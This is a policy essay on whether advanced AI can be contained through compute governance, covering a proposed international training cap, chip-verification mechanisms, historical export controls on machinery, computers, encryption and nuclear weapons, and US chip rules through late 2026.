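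Great powers will have plenty of chips, so Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence to restrain them. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would threaten to sabotage its AI projects with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on its data centres. But rivals would all gain from keeping advanced AI, like fissile material, away from terrorists, so they might cooperate on tracking chips while competing in other areas.

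### An international cap on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants to go much further. It fears that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and in 2023 it began shifting its focus from technical research to policy, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Its Technical Governance Team has drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text with a commentary. A shorter draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development.

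The central provision of the agreement limits the total computation that a developer may use to train a model:

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The developer reports its code and data, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
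| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

An international technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The cap is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, three times as much as the agreement would allow.

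To enforce the cap, governments would register hardware. Within 120 days they would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspection. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

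The limit on clusters is meant to make the limit on training hard to break. Sixteen H100s, used efficiently, need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore train a small model without permission, but would need years to exceed the cap.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, while Scher and colleagues want nobody to train such models. Their proposed agreement would avoid the problem of leaks, but only if it starts in time. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Many of them were open-weight, so people could keep using them under the agreement. If one of them could cause a catastrophe, or do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would have to police what people did with it as well as what they trained.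 Scher and colleagues expect that to be much more invasive and perhaps impossible. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially, but that assumption becomes less safe the longer governments wait.

### Uranium that keeps shrinking

Toner rejects the comparison with uranium because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. She imagines a world in which engineers keep finding ways to make a small nuclear weapon from less uranium, with less enrichment. At first, governments only have to watch large stocks and advanced enrichment plants. But because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, they eventually have to watch anyone who owns enough land. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but she thinks AI is developing this way.

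The objection is as serious for a treaty as for an export ban. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP when the agreement begins will need only 10<sup>22</sup> a little over four years later, and an unregistered cluster could train it in a week. To prevent this with the register alone, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. After three years, they would have to register computers less powerful than a single H100.

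Sastry and colleagues largely agree with Toner, and expect this trend to erode many controls on chips. They also advise governments to exempt small-scale computing from the controls, and to use the powerful computers they can govern to build defences against AI beyond their control. This is close to Toner's position. The four properties that Sastry and colleagues identify strongly support the claim that governments can control the frontier, but offer much weaker support for the claim that they can contain a fixed capability.

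### Lower thresholds and limits on research

One possible reply is that the thresholds can fall as well. In the draft agreement, the head of the technical body may change them immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approves it. This would work for a few years, until the thresholds reached ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues aren't sure anyone could monitor such machines, and they think it would be wrong to try.

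They therefore propose to restrict research that makes AI cheaper. In Toner's analogy, governments would stop engineers from learning how to make a bomb with less uranium. The agreement would restrict research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, ways to train them across many scattered sites, and better AI chips. If the technical body prohibited a line of research outright, nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

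The restrictions are also meant to prevent sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another discovery on that scale could make the thresholds obsolete before anyone could lower them. A completely different approach to AI might need far less computation, and Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would fail if such an approach succeeded.

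Limits on compute might slow research on algorithms even if it isn't banned, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Sastry and colleagues note that compute is arguably a large part of why algorithms improve. They also warn that restrictions give people another reason to look for more efficient methods, although they think the incentives are already very strong.

Restricting research would be much more intrusive than counting chips. Every country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish those who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on restricted topics, monitor their employment, and place auditors in some organisations. The number of people affected would depend on who can make a discovery that matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical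 staff, that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and that millions or tens of millions know the basics. Governments could plausibly keep track of the company staff, but not of everyone who knows the basics.

US law has restricted research before. Since 1946 it has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government, though the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the powers they propose, but reply that superintelligence might otherwise leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. A reader who expects superintelligence soon may find that persuasive. For a government mainly worried about AI-assisted hacking, such powers look very hard to justify, and the scheme may well fail Suleyman's test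 that containment must not invite a dystopia.

It would also require extraordinary cooperation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the agreement elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore need nearly every other state to join. It would deny chips to those that refused, impose sanctions if necessary and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects. The United States would also have to give up its lead. The proposal acknowledges that neither the United States nor China was willing to agree to this in 2025, and its supporters suggest starting with smaller steps that build confidence.

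### Which checks exist

States that don't trust each other would need a way to confirm that nobody was cheating. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. Some of the main ones are:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records; coarse monitoring of electricity use; physical inspection; export controls |
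| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers; a register of chips; software that estimates a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant meters on chips; cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model; built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve; chips that cannot join large clusters |

The location check is one of the most promising chip controls. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

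A treaty depends more on checking what chips are doing, and the tools for this are less mature. Software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but only when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. The H100 has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner could probably tamper with them. The chip can also produce a secure record of what it has run. As of April 2026, however, this did not work across several chips, and leading models are trained on thousands.

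Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed. Tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Some ideas may be obsolete before anyone builds them. One proposal would slow the connections between chips so that nobody could combine them into a large cluster, but start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections.

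The agreement would start with older methods instead. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would watch registered data centres, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites in a similar way, and Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now. But inspectors can only visit the places they know about. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 10,000 chips is relatively easy to find, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult, although their register starts at just over 16 chips.

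### What this view needs to be true

Chip controls can contain AI more widely only if dangerous abilities continue to require hardware that governments can find. The plan to track chips like uranium also depends on developers keeping any model with such an ability private and safe from theft. If people can eventually reproduce such an ability on ordinary computers, tracking high-end chips will no longer help.

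An international cap could still work as costs fall, but only if the limits on research slowed that decline enough. The United States and China would have to accept inspections, lower the thresholds together when necessary, and bring in or restrain everyone else. They would also have to start before anyone had trained a model that was dangerous just to run.

Both plans depend on chip production remaining concentrated while engineers build better checks. Ansari cites estimates that tamper-resistant meters would take five and a half to eight years to develop and deploy. If China or anyone else built an independent supply of advanced chips before then, it might never install the meters. If limits on research proved unenforceable, governments could still use chips to restrict who builds the largest models, but that is the narrower kind of control that Toner already thinks is realistic.

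## How steam, computers, encryption and nuclear technology compare with AI

Past attempts to stop technologies from spreading are a better guide to what controls on AI might achieve than Suleyman's claim that useful technologies always spread, because he bases that claim on technologies that did spread. Governments have tried to keep spinning machines, computers, encryption software and nuclear weapons from their rivals. The least effective of these efforts caused almost no delay, while those against nuclear weapons have kept them from most countries for eighty years.

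### How fast technologies spread anyway

Most technologies spread slowly even when nobody tries to stop them, so the delay under an export ban has to be compared with the ordinary delay. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster. The delay also varied widely. Their 2008 draft gave an average of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39.

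Comin and Hobijn infer when a country adopted a technology from the growth in its use there. Each new version of a technology benefits a recent adopter more than a country that has had the technology for decades. The curve of use therefore bends most in the early years, and the bend indicates when the country adopted the technology.

Later studies with more technologies reached similar averages. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) found 42 years for 25 technologies. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, found 41 years for 31 technologies, with wide variation:

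| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines (spindles) | 1779 | 117 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Fink and colleagues fit a line to these lags, ln(lag) = 4.35 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820), so the lag falls by about 1.1% with each later year of invention. The line gives a lag of about 122 years for a technology invented in 1779. Extended to 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, it gives about eight years. This is probably too long for AI, because people reach hosted models through phones and internet connections they already have.

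These averages have the same bias as Suleyman's examples, because Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor economies had widely adopted. They also describe whole economies, but a hostile government or criminal group may need only one working copy.

### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its new machines, and the people who understood them, from leaving the country. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists the statutes, starting with one from 1695 that covered stocking-knitting frames. An act of 1718 aimed to stop skilled workers from taking their trades abroad, and later acts extended the bans to most textile machinery, metalworking tools and equipment for making paper, glass and pottery. A captain who knowingly carried banned tools forfeited £100, according to The Gazette, the government's official journal.

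Workers left Britain despite the law against it. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789, having memorized the design of Richard Arkwright's spinning machine. He had a version running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, 21 years after Arkwright patented his. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, began building spinning machines in Belgium in 1799. France had been illegally recruiting British workers and acquiring machines for decades, according to *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of the two countries' rivalry.

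Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* explains that a machine or a drawing was often useless without someone who had worked with it. The shortage of such people abroad slowed the spread of the technology more reliably than the customs service did, so Britain lost most of its protection when they emigrated.

Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 but kept the ban on exporting machinery until 1843. By the end of the ban, the government let anyone export steam engines and licensed exports of the machines that prepared cotton and wool for spinning. It still prohibited exports of many machines for the later stages, which smugglers supplied. Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, the record of an 1841 Commons debate, gives the machine makers' own estimate that smuggling out a complete cotton mill added about 25% to the price. One exporter boasted of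 shipping 500 blades for finishing woollen cloth by declaring them as "Chaff Cutters", which are farm tools.

Hansard records William Gladstone, the future prime minister, arguing in 1843 for repeal of Britain's ban on machinery exports. He argued that lifting the ban would save a foreign manufacturer only 5% to 10% on machinery, after transport and import duty. Machinery made up at most 5% of the value of the finished cloth, so the ban raised a rival's costs by at most 0.5%. A control on AI chips could hurt a rival much more, because computing power accounts for a far larger share of the cost of a leading model.

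Gladstone also blamed the ban for helping Belgium become a competitor. Belgian machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although he admitted that 1838 was an unusually speculative year. His evidence came partly from machine makers who wanted to export, so he may have exaggerated. But a customs official had told Parliament in 1824 that the law did not work, and the same official repeated this in 1841.

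The bans probably delayed America and Belgium by a couple of decades at most, and some of that time would have passed without any law. In a separate study of the Philadelphia region, *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy attributes the timing of the transfer to market forces and technical constraints as well as to deliberate efforts to help or hinder it. The bans can't have been the main obstacle for most countries, because Parliament lifted the last of them 64 years after the invention of the spinning mule, and the average country in Fink and colleagues' sample took another half century to adopt the technology.

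### Computers and the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on what they would not sell to communist countries. It lasted until 1994 and covered many advanced technologies, including computers.

CoCom's export controls could not keep the Soviet Union from having computers. Soviet engineers had built a working electronic computer by the early 1950s, according to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*. The controls had the more limited aim of slowing the improvement of Soviet weapons and making Moscow pay for research it would otherwise have taken from the West, according to *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 review of export policy by a panel of the US National Academies.

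A great deal of Western technology leaked to the Soviet Union despite export controls. Papers that a Soviet intelligence officer passed to France show that Soviet collectors met more than 3,500 specific requests for Western hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980. The Soviets estimated that about 70% of the items they acquired were subject to export controls. The National Academies panel reports that the share was much the same over the next five years, after a period of relatively loose controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) listed computers among the technologies that the CIA expected Soviet and East European agents to pursue even harder.

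The Soviet Union stayed behind the United States in computing. In the 1970s, as Washington blocked the sale of a $13 million computer to the Soviets, Time magazine reported that Western experts put Soviet computers three to ten years behind American ones, with no sign of the gap closing. At the end of 1988, American estimates still put the lag at about five to ten years in many computer technologies.

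Computers improved so quickly that a stolen one was out of date by the time Soviet engineers had learned to make more. In the late 1960s the Soviet bloc decided to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The first copies appeared in 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. This rapid improvement helped the countries that controlled computer exports, even though it also made older machines cheap and common.

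Western export controls explain only part of the Soviet lag in computing. Soviet planners gave factories little reason to innovate, and the decision to copy IBM committed Soviet engineers to a design that others were about to replace. In a history thesis on the 1960s, Cappiello (2010) argues that Western controls and Soviet policy shaped each other and together widened the gap far more than anyone expected. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without CoCom.

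*U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*, a 1988 press report, describes a study which concluded that export controls had kept some technologies out of communist countries but put American manufacturers at a growing disadvantage. CoCom depended on allies' cooperation because more and more of them could make the equipment themselves.

CoCom's controls leaked constantly but may still have helped to preserve a lead of several years, which suggests that controls on AI should not be judged by whether anything leaks. However, CoCom was aimed at a command economy, and a rival with strong private companies might have caught up.

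### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key, and far longer than the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key.

For export purposes, the United States long treated nearly all encryption as a weapon. Before 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, American companies could generally sell commercial encryption abroad only with 40-bit keys, except to banks and some other customers. The government wanted its intelligence and police agencies to be able to read foreign messages when necessary. Explaining encryption software to a foreigner could also count as an export, so an American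 who discussed advanced methods at an international conference risked breaking the law.

Until the 1970s, expensive machines and official secrecy kept most serious cryptography inside governments. University researchers then published their own techniques, and by the early 1990s an ordinary home computer could run them. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Later versions used a 128-bit encryption method from Switzerland, so American law was restricting the export of technology partly invented abroad.

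Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 about eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption. The researchers judged the foreign products comparable in quality to American ones on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, which opposed US export controls on encryption, paid for part of the survey, but the products were on sale, so anyone could check them.

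An official American study from 1996, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that the export rules may have discouraged American software makers, who still dominated the world market, from improving security. Most people use whatever security comes with their software, so the rules probably did keep strong encryption from millions of ordinary users abroad. But they did very little to keep it from a terrorist or a foreign ministry willing to look for it, and those are the users that containment most needs to stop.

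The controls also gave foreign companies an opening. Brokat, a German company, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and within four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software.

The government loosened its controls on encryption exports in stages. It allowed 56-bit exports to most destinations in 1998. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that one set of restrictions violated free speech, although other courts disagreed. In January 2000, new rules let companies export encryption with keys of any length to most private customers after a technical review. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) emphasises that the government could still review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016)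 describes encryption as available for sale or free download all over the world.

Easy copying defeated these controls. A customs officer could at least search a ship for parts of a spinning machine, but one person could send PGP to thousands of people and still keep the original. The controls delayed strong encryption in mass-market software for most of the 1990s, but they hardly delayed anyone determined to get it.

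### Nuclear weapons

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later, with help from spies inside the American project. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. If the spread had continued at its early pace, about 18 would have it today, but only nine do. A tenth, South Africa, built a small arsenal and then dismantled it.

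Governments first tried to contain nuclear technology through secrecy, and later added inspections, export controls and a treaty. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament.

Nuclear knowledge leaked too. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also received a design for a bomb, but gave up its programme in 2003 without having produced the material to make one.

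Making that material is most of the work of building a bomb, which is the main reason why a leaked design has not been enough. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the type that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to around 90%. Enrichment takes a large plant with thousands of centrifuges. A state can instead make plutonium in a reactor, but both routes are expensive and fairly hard to hide, and every additional bomb needs more material.

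Weak demand also helped contain nuclear weapons. They have no everyday civilian use, so no customers opposed a ban. Germany and Japan could probably have built them but relied on American protection. Nuclear technology as a whole was much harder to contain. Around thirty countries generate nuclear electricity, and India made the plutonium for its first test in 1974 in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

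Efforts to contain nuclear weapons have involved sanctions, sabotage and air strikes as well as inspections, and they failed against several determined states. They delayed the Soviet Union by four years at most, India by nearly three decades, and most other countries indefinitely.

### The seven questions answered

The answers below are judgements, and some could change depending on the date or version of the technology considered. The second column covers the period of the export ban, and the computers column covers the larger machines that CoCom tried to control.

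| Question | Textile machines | Computers | Encryption | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce, visible physical input? | No: iron, wood and brass | Partly: advanced components and the tools to make them | No | Yes: enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips for training; far fewer to run one copy |
| Cost of the first unit | Moderate | Millions of dollars | Low | Billions of dollars | Hundreds of millions of dollars at the frontier |
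| Number of producers | Many workshops, soon in several countries | Dozens of companies, mostly in the West and Japan | Hundreds of companies, plus volunteers | Nine states | A few at the frontier, many behind it |
| Cost of a copy | Nearly that of the first | High for hardware | Almost nothing | High | Almost nothing for anyone with the weights |
| Fall in the cost of reproduction | Slow | Fast | Fast | Slow | Very fast |
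| Dependence on skilled people | Very high | High for making them | High for design, low for use | High | High for training, low for use |
| Breadth of demand | One large industry in many countries | Most of the economy | Anyone with data to protect | A few states | Most of the economy |

No earlier technology matches AI in every row. AI resembles nuclear weapons in some rows and encryption in others, and which comparison matters depends mainly on whether someone is training a model or already has its weights.

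### Training resembles the nuclear case

A company that wants to train a leading model needs large quantities of specialised equipment that few suppliers can make. Like a state that wants to enrich uranium, it can have the right design and still lack the equipment to use it. This supports the hope that governments can restrain the development of the most advanced models.

The likeness between AI chips and uranium weakens over time because a given ability takes less and less computing, as Toner's version of the comparison shows. A bomb uses up its uranium, but a chip can train one model after another, so a smuggled chip stays useful for years. Weapons-grade uranium also has few civilian uses, while the chips that train a dangerous model also run harmless products for millions of customers.

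The organisations that control nuclear technology and AI also have different motives. A nuclear state wants to keep its weapons to itself, so the owners of nuclear technology were usually the ones guarding it. An AI company has to sell access to its models to recover the cost of training them, and may release an older model's weights for free to attract developers.

### A released model resembles encryption

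Once a developer publishes a model's weights, export law can do little to stop them from spreading, just as it did little to stop the encryption program PGP. The people most determined to have the file will be among the first to get it. A control that only makes the file inconvenient to find might repeat the American mistake of the 1990s, when export controls mainly left ordinary users without strong encryption.

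A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, so companies had no realistic way to hold the technology back once a method was published. Nobody can work out a leading AI model's weights from a paper about it. The weights have to be trained, stolen or given away, so a developer can keep a model private long after its general design is known.

Running the model may be a further obstacle. PGP worked on a home computer, while a large model may need a rack of expensive chips, at least until someone makes a smaller one with the same ability. Models also go out of date. A good 128-bit encryption program from the 1990s can still protect a message today, but a leaked model from three years ago is much less capable than what the leading companies have now, although it may still be enough for a particular crime.

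Strong encryption mostly protects its users, and governments that lost control of it still had other ways to investigate criminals. Losing control of a model that made it easy to attack power grids would be much worse, so governments might make sacrifices to contain it that they refused to make for encryption.

### Demand resembles electricity and computing

Companies and governments want AI for many different purposes, as they wanted electric motors and computers, so a general ban is very unlikely to last. AI also differs in this way from nuclear weapons, which most countries could forgo without becoming poorer.

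Electricity took decades to spread, partly because every town needed wires and every factory needed new machines. Companies have to reorganise in some of the same ways to use AI, but they can get it over existing networks, so it should spread faster. Those networks also let a developer host a model and sell access to it without handing over the model itself, which the makers of electric motors could not do with their motors.

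Britain had hoped for something similar when it exported cloth but banned the export of looms. Gladstone argued that if Britain wanted to keep foreign manufacturers from competing, it should also ban the export of yarn, because they were using British yarn to make finer fabrics of their own. An AI company has a comparable problem when a rival trains a new model on its model's answers.

### What four cases cannot settle

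These cases are well known partly because of how they ended, and a different selection might suggest a different lesson. They are also not independent, since the same Western governments ran most of the controls, and CoCom's lists included encryption.

There are also more possible explanations than cases. Nuclear weapons differ from encryption in nearly every row of the table, so comparing the two can't prove that scarce material did more to contain nuclear weapons than weak demand or the fear of nuclear war. The evidence that scarce material mattered comes from the nuclear case itself, where states that obtained designs still spent years trying to produce the material. The evidence about skilled workers in textiles also comes from within a single case, and this kind of evidence is stronger than a count of successes and failures.

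Nuclear weapons are only one case, but they show that governments can keep a powerful technology from most of the world for decades after others have learned how it works. AI may be harder to contain, because almost nobody wanted to buy nuclear weapons, while AI companies already have hundreds of millions of users.

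## How firmly the chip supply chain can be controlled

The United States and its allies firmly control chip manufacturing but have much less control over where the chips end up. China cannot yet make enough advanced chips, but its AI companies have bought, smuggled and rented American ones. Until November 2026, the US government did little to stop them from using chips in other countries. States that wanted a nuclear bomb had fewer options. They usually had to make their own enriched uranium, because almost nobody would sell it to them.

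### From lithography machine to data centre

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon with light, one layer at a time. A finer pattern fits more components into the same area, so the chip does more work for the same electricity. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. According to 80,000 Hours, the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of these machines to China since 2019. A rival would have to reproduce ASML's light source and mirrors, along with a network of specialist suppliers that took decades to develop.

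Older machines use light of a longer wavelength. Chinese factories can still print quite fine patterns with them by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra exposure costs money and adds to the risk of ruining the chip, so China can make decent AI chips but can't make enough of them or match the best ones.

Nvidia and most other designers of AI chips rely on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them. A new factory for advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. Its owner then needs the skill to achieve a high yield (the share of chips that work).

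An AI chip also needs memory fast enough to keep it supplied with data. This high-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of thin memory chips mounted beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and the United States has banned its sale to China since December 2024. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of this year's AI chips. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

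Nvidia is hard to replace because programmers have spent nearly two decades writing software for its chips, and moving that software to another company's chips takes time. Nvidia can also cut off supply quickly. In November 2026 it told the companies that build servers around its chips, including Dell and Supermicro, to stop shipping those servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026).

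80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Much of the production counted as American takes place in Taiwan, with Dutch machines and Korean memory, so the United States needs its allies' help to maintain the controls. CoCom's Cold War export controls also depended on allies, but today's controls on manufacturing are considerably stronger because nobody has yet matched the best machines from the Dutch company ASML.

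### How Chinese companies get computing power

Estimates of China's total computing power are rough. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that China had bought, smuggled, made or could access abroad, and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same peak speed). A ChinaTalk analysis of demand then reached the same figure by estimating that training models and serving users required at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, and assuming that only 20% of the country's chips were working at any moment.

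The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 20% is largely a guess. ChinaTalk gives a range of 10% to 30%, which would put the total from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a higher estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute puts China's computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and, before the new American rule, forecast 8.8 million by the end of 2027. Chips designed in the United States would provide about 65% of the 2027 total. Even so, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

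Some American chips reach China legally. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Nvidia sells these cards for gaming and design, and they fall just under the limits in the export rules. In January, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, also made it easier to sell China better chips, such as Nvidia's H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that licences would be refused with case-by-case review. Under one of the conditions in the Federal Register, a company may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China as it ships to US customers. To protect Chinese chipmakers, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying H200s.

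Other chips arrive by diversion, in which someone buys them for a permitted country and then moves them to a forbidden one. 80,000 Hours describes a smuggling network that replaced the labels on Nvidia chips with those of an invented brand and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth. Scher and colleagues' figure for a cluster of 16 H100s implies a price of about $31,000 per chip. At that price, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 chips, or about 0.1% of the Institute for Progress's total for China. But this was only one network, and ChinaTalk lists smuggling among the biggest uncertainties in its count.

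Enforcement can make chips harder to divert. When the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export AI chips. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, although some of the trade may have moved to other countries.

Chinese companies can avoid smuggling chips by renting them abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. They carried their training data in suitcases that each held 15 hard drives, and planned to fly home with the finished model. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* describes much larger companies training their latest models in Singapore and Malaysia, in data centres owned by non-Chinese companies that could lawfully buy the chips and sell access to them.

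The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese companies rented the equivalent of 1 million H100s abroad in 2026 and would rent 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By its estimate, renting would supply more than 40% of the growth in China's computing power over that period.

### The rule of November 2026

An American rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing chip restrictions by renting chips in foreign data centres (BIS, 2026). It is an interim final rule, which means that it applies while BIS collects public comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

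Under the main provision, anyone who sends advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The rule also applies to companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo, and it covers their foreign subsidiaries.

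The restriction still applies after the chips are sold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre that bought its chips to serve other customers needs permission before it starts renting that much computing power to a Chinese company. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between several buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that share their work.

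Sellers must find out how a data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses to say, the rule treats the seller as knowing of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also applies when the direct customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company. It exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS.

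A separate provision requires a licence for shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher in these five countries. Companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips there without a licence, but their suppliers must report the shipments every month. Holland &amp; Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

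Data centres that were already renting this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. VOA, the American broadcaster, reports that BIS confirmed the 17 February 2027 deadline in guidance published on 1 December. BIS will consider each application separately, so the rule could amount to a near-ban or a lot of paperwork, depending on how many licences it grants.

Within days of the rule, Nvidia had halted shipments and, according to The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia*, bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for Aolani, a Singaporean company that had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* quotes a cloud executive who complained of "sheer chaos in the region" because nobody knew how to apply for a licence. Some of this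 disruption may end once companies understand the procedure.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation to regulate it. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January, but it has not become law. If a court decided that BIS lacked the authority, data centres could resume renting chips to Chinese companies.

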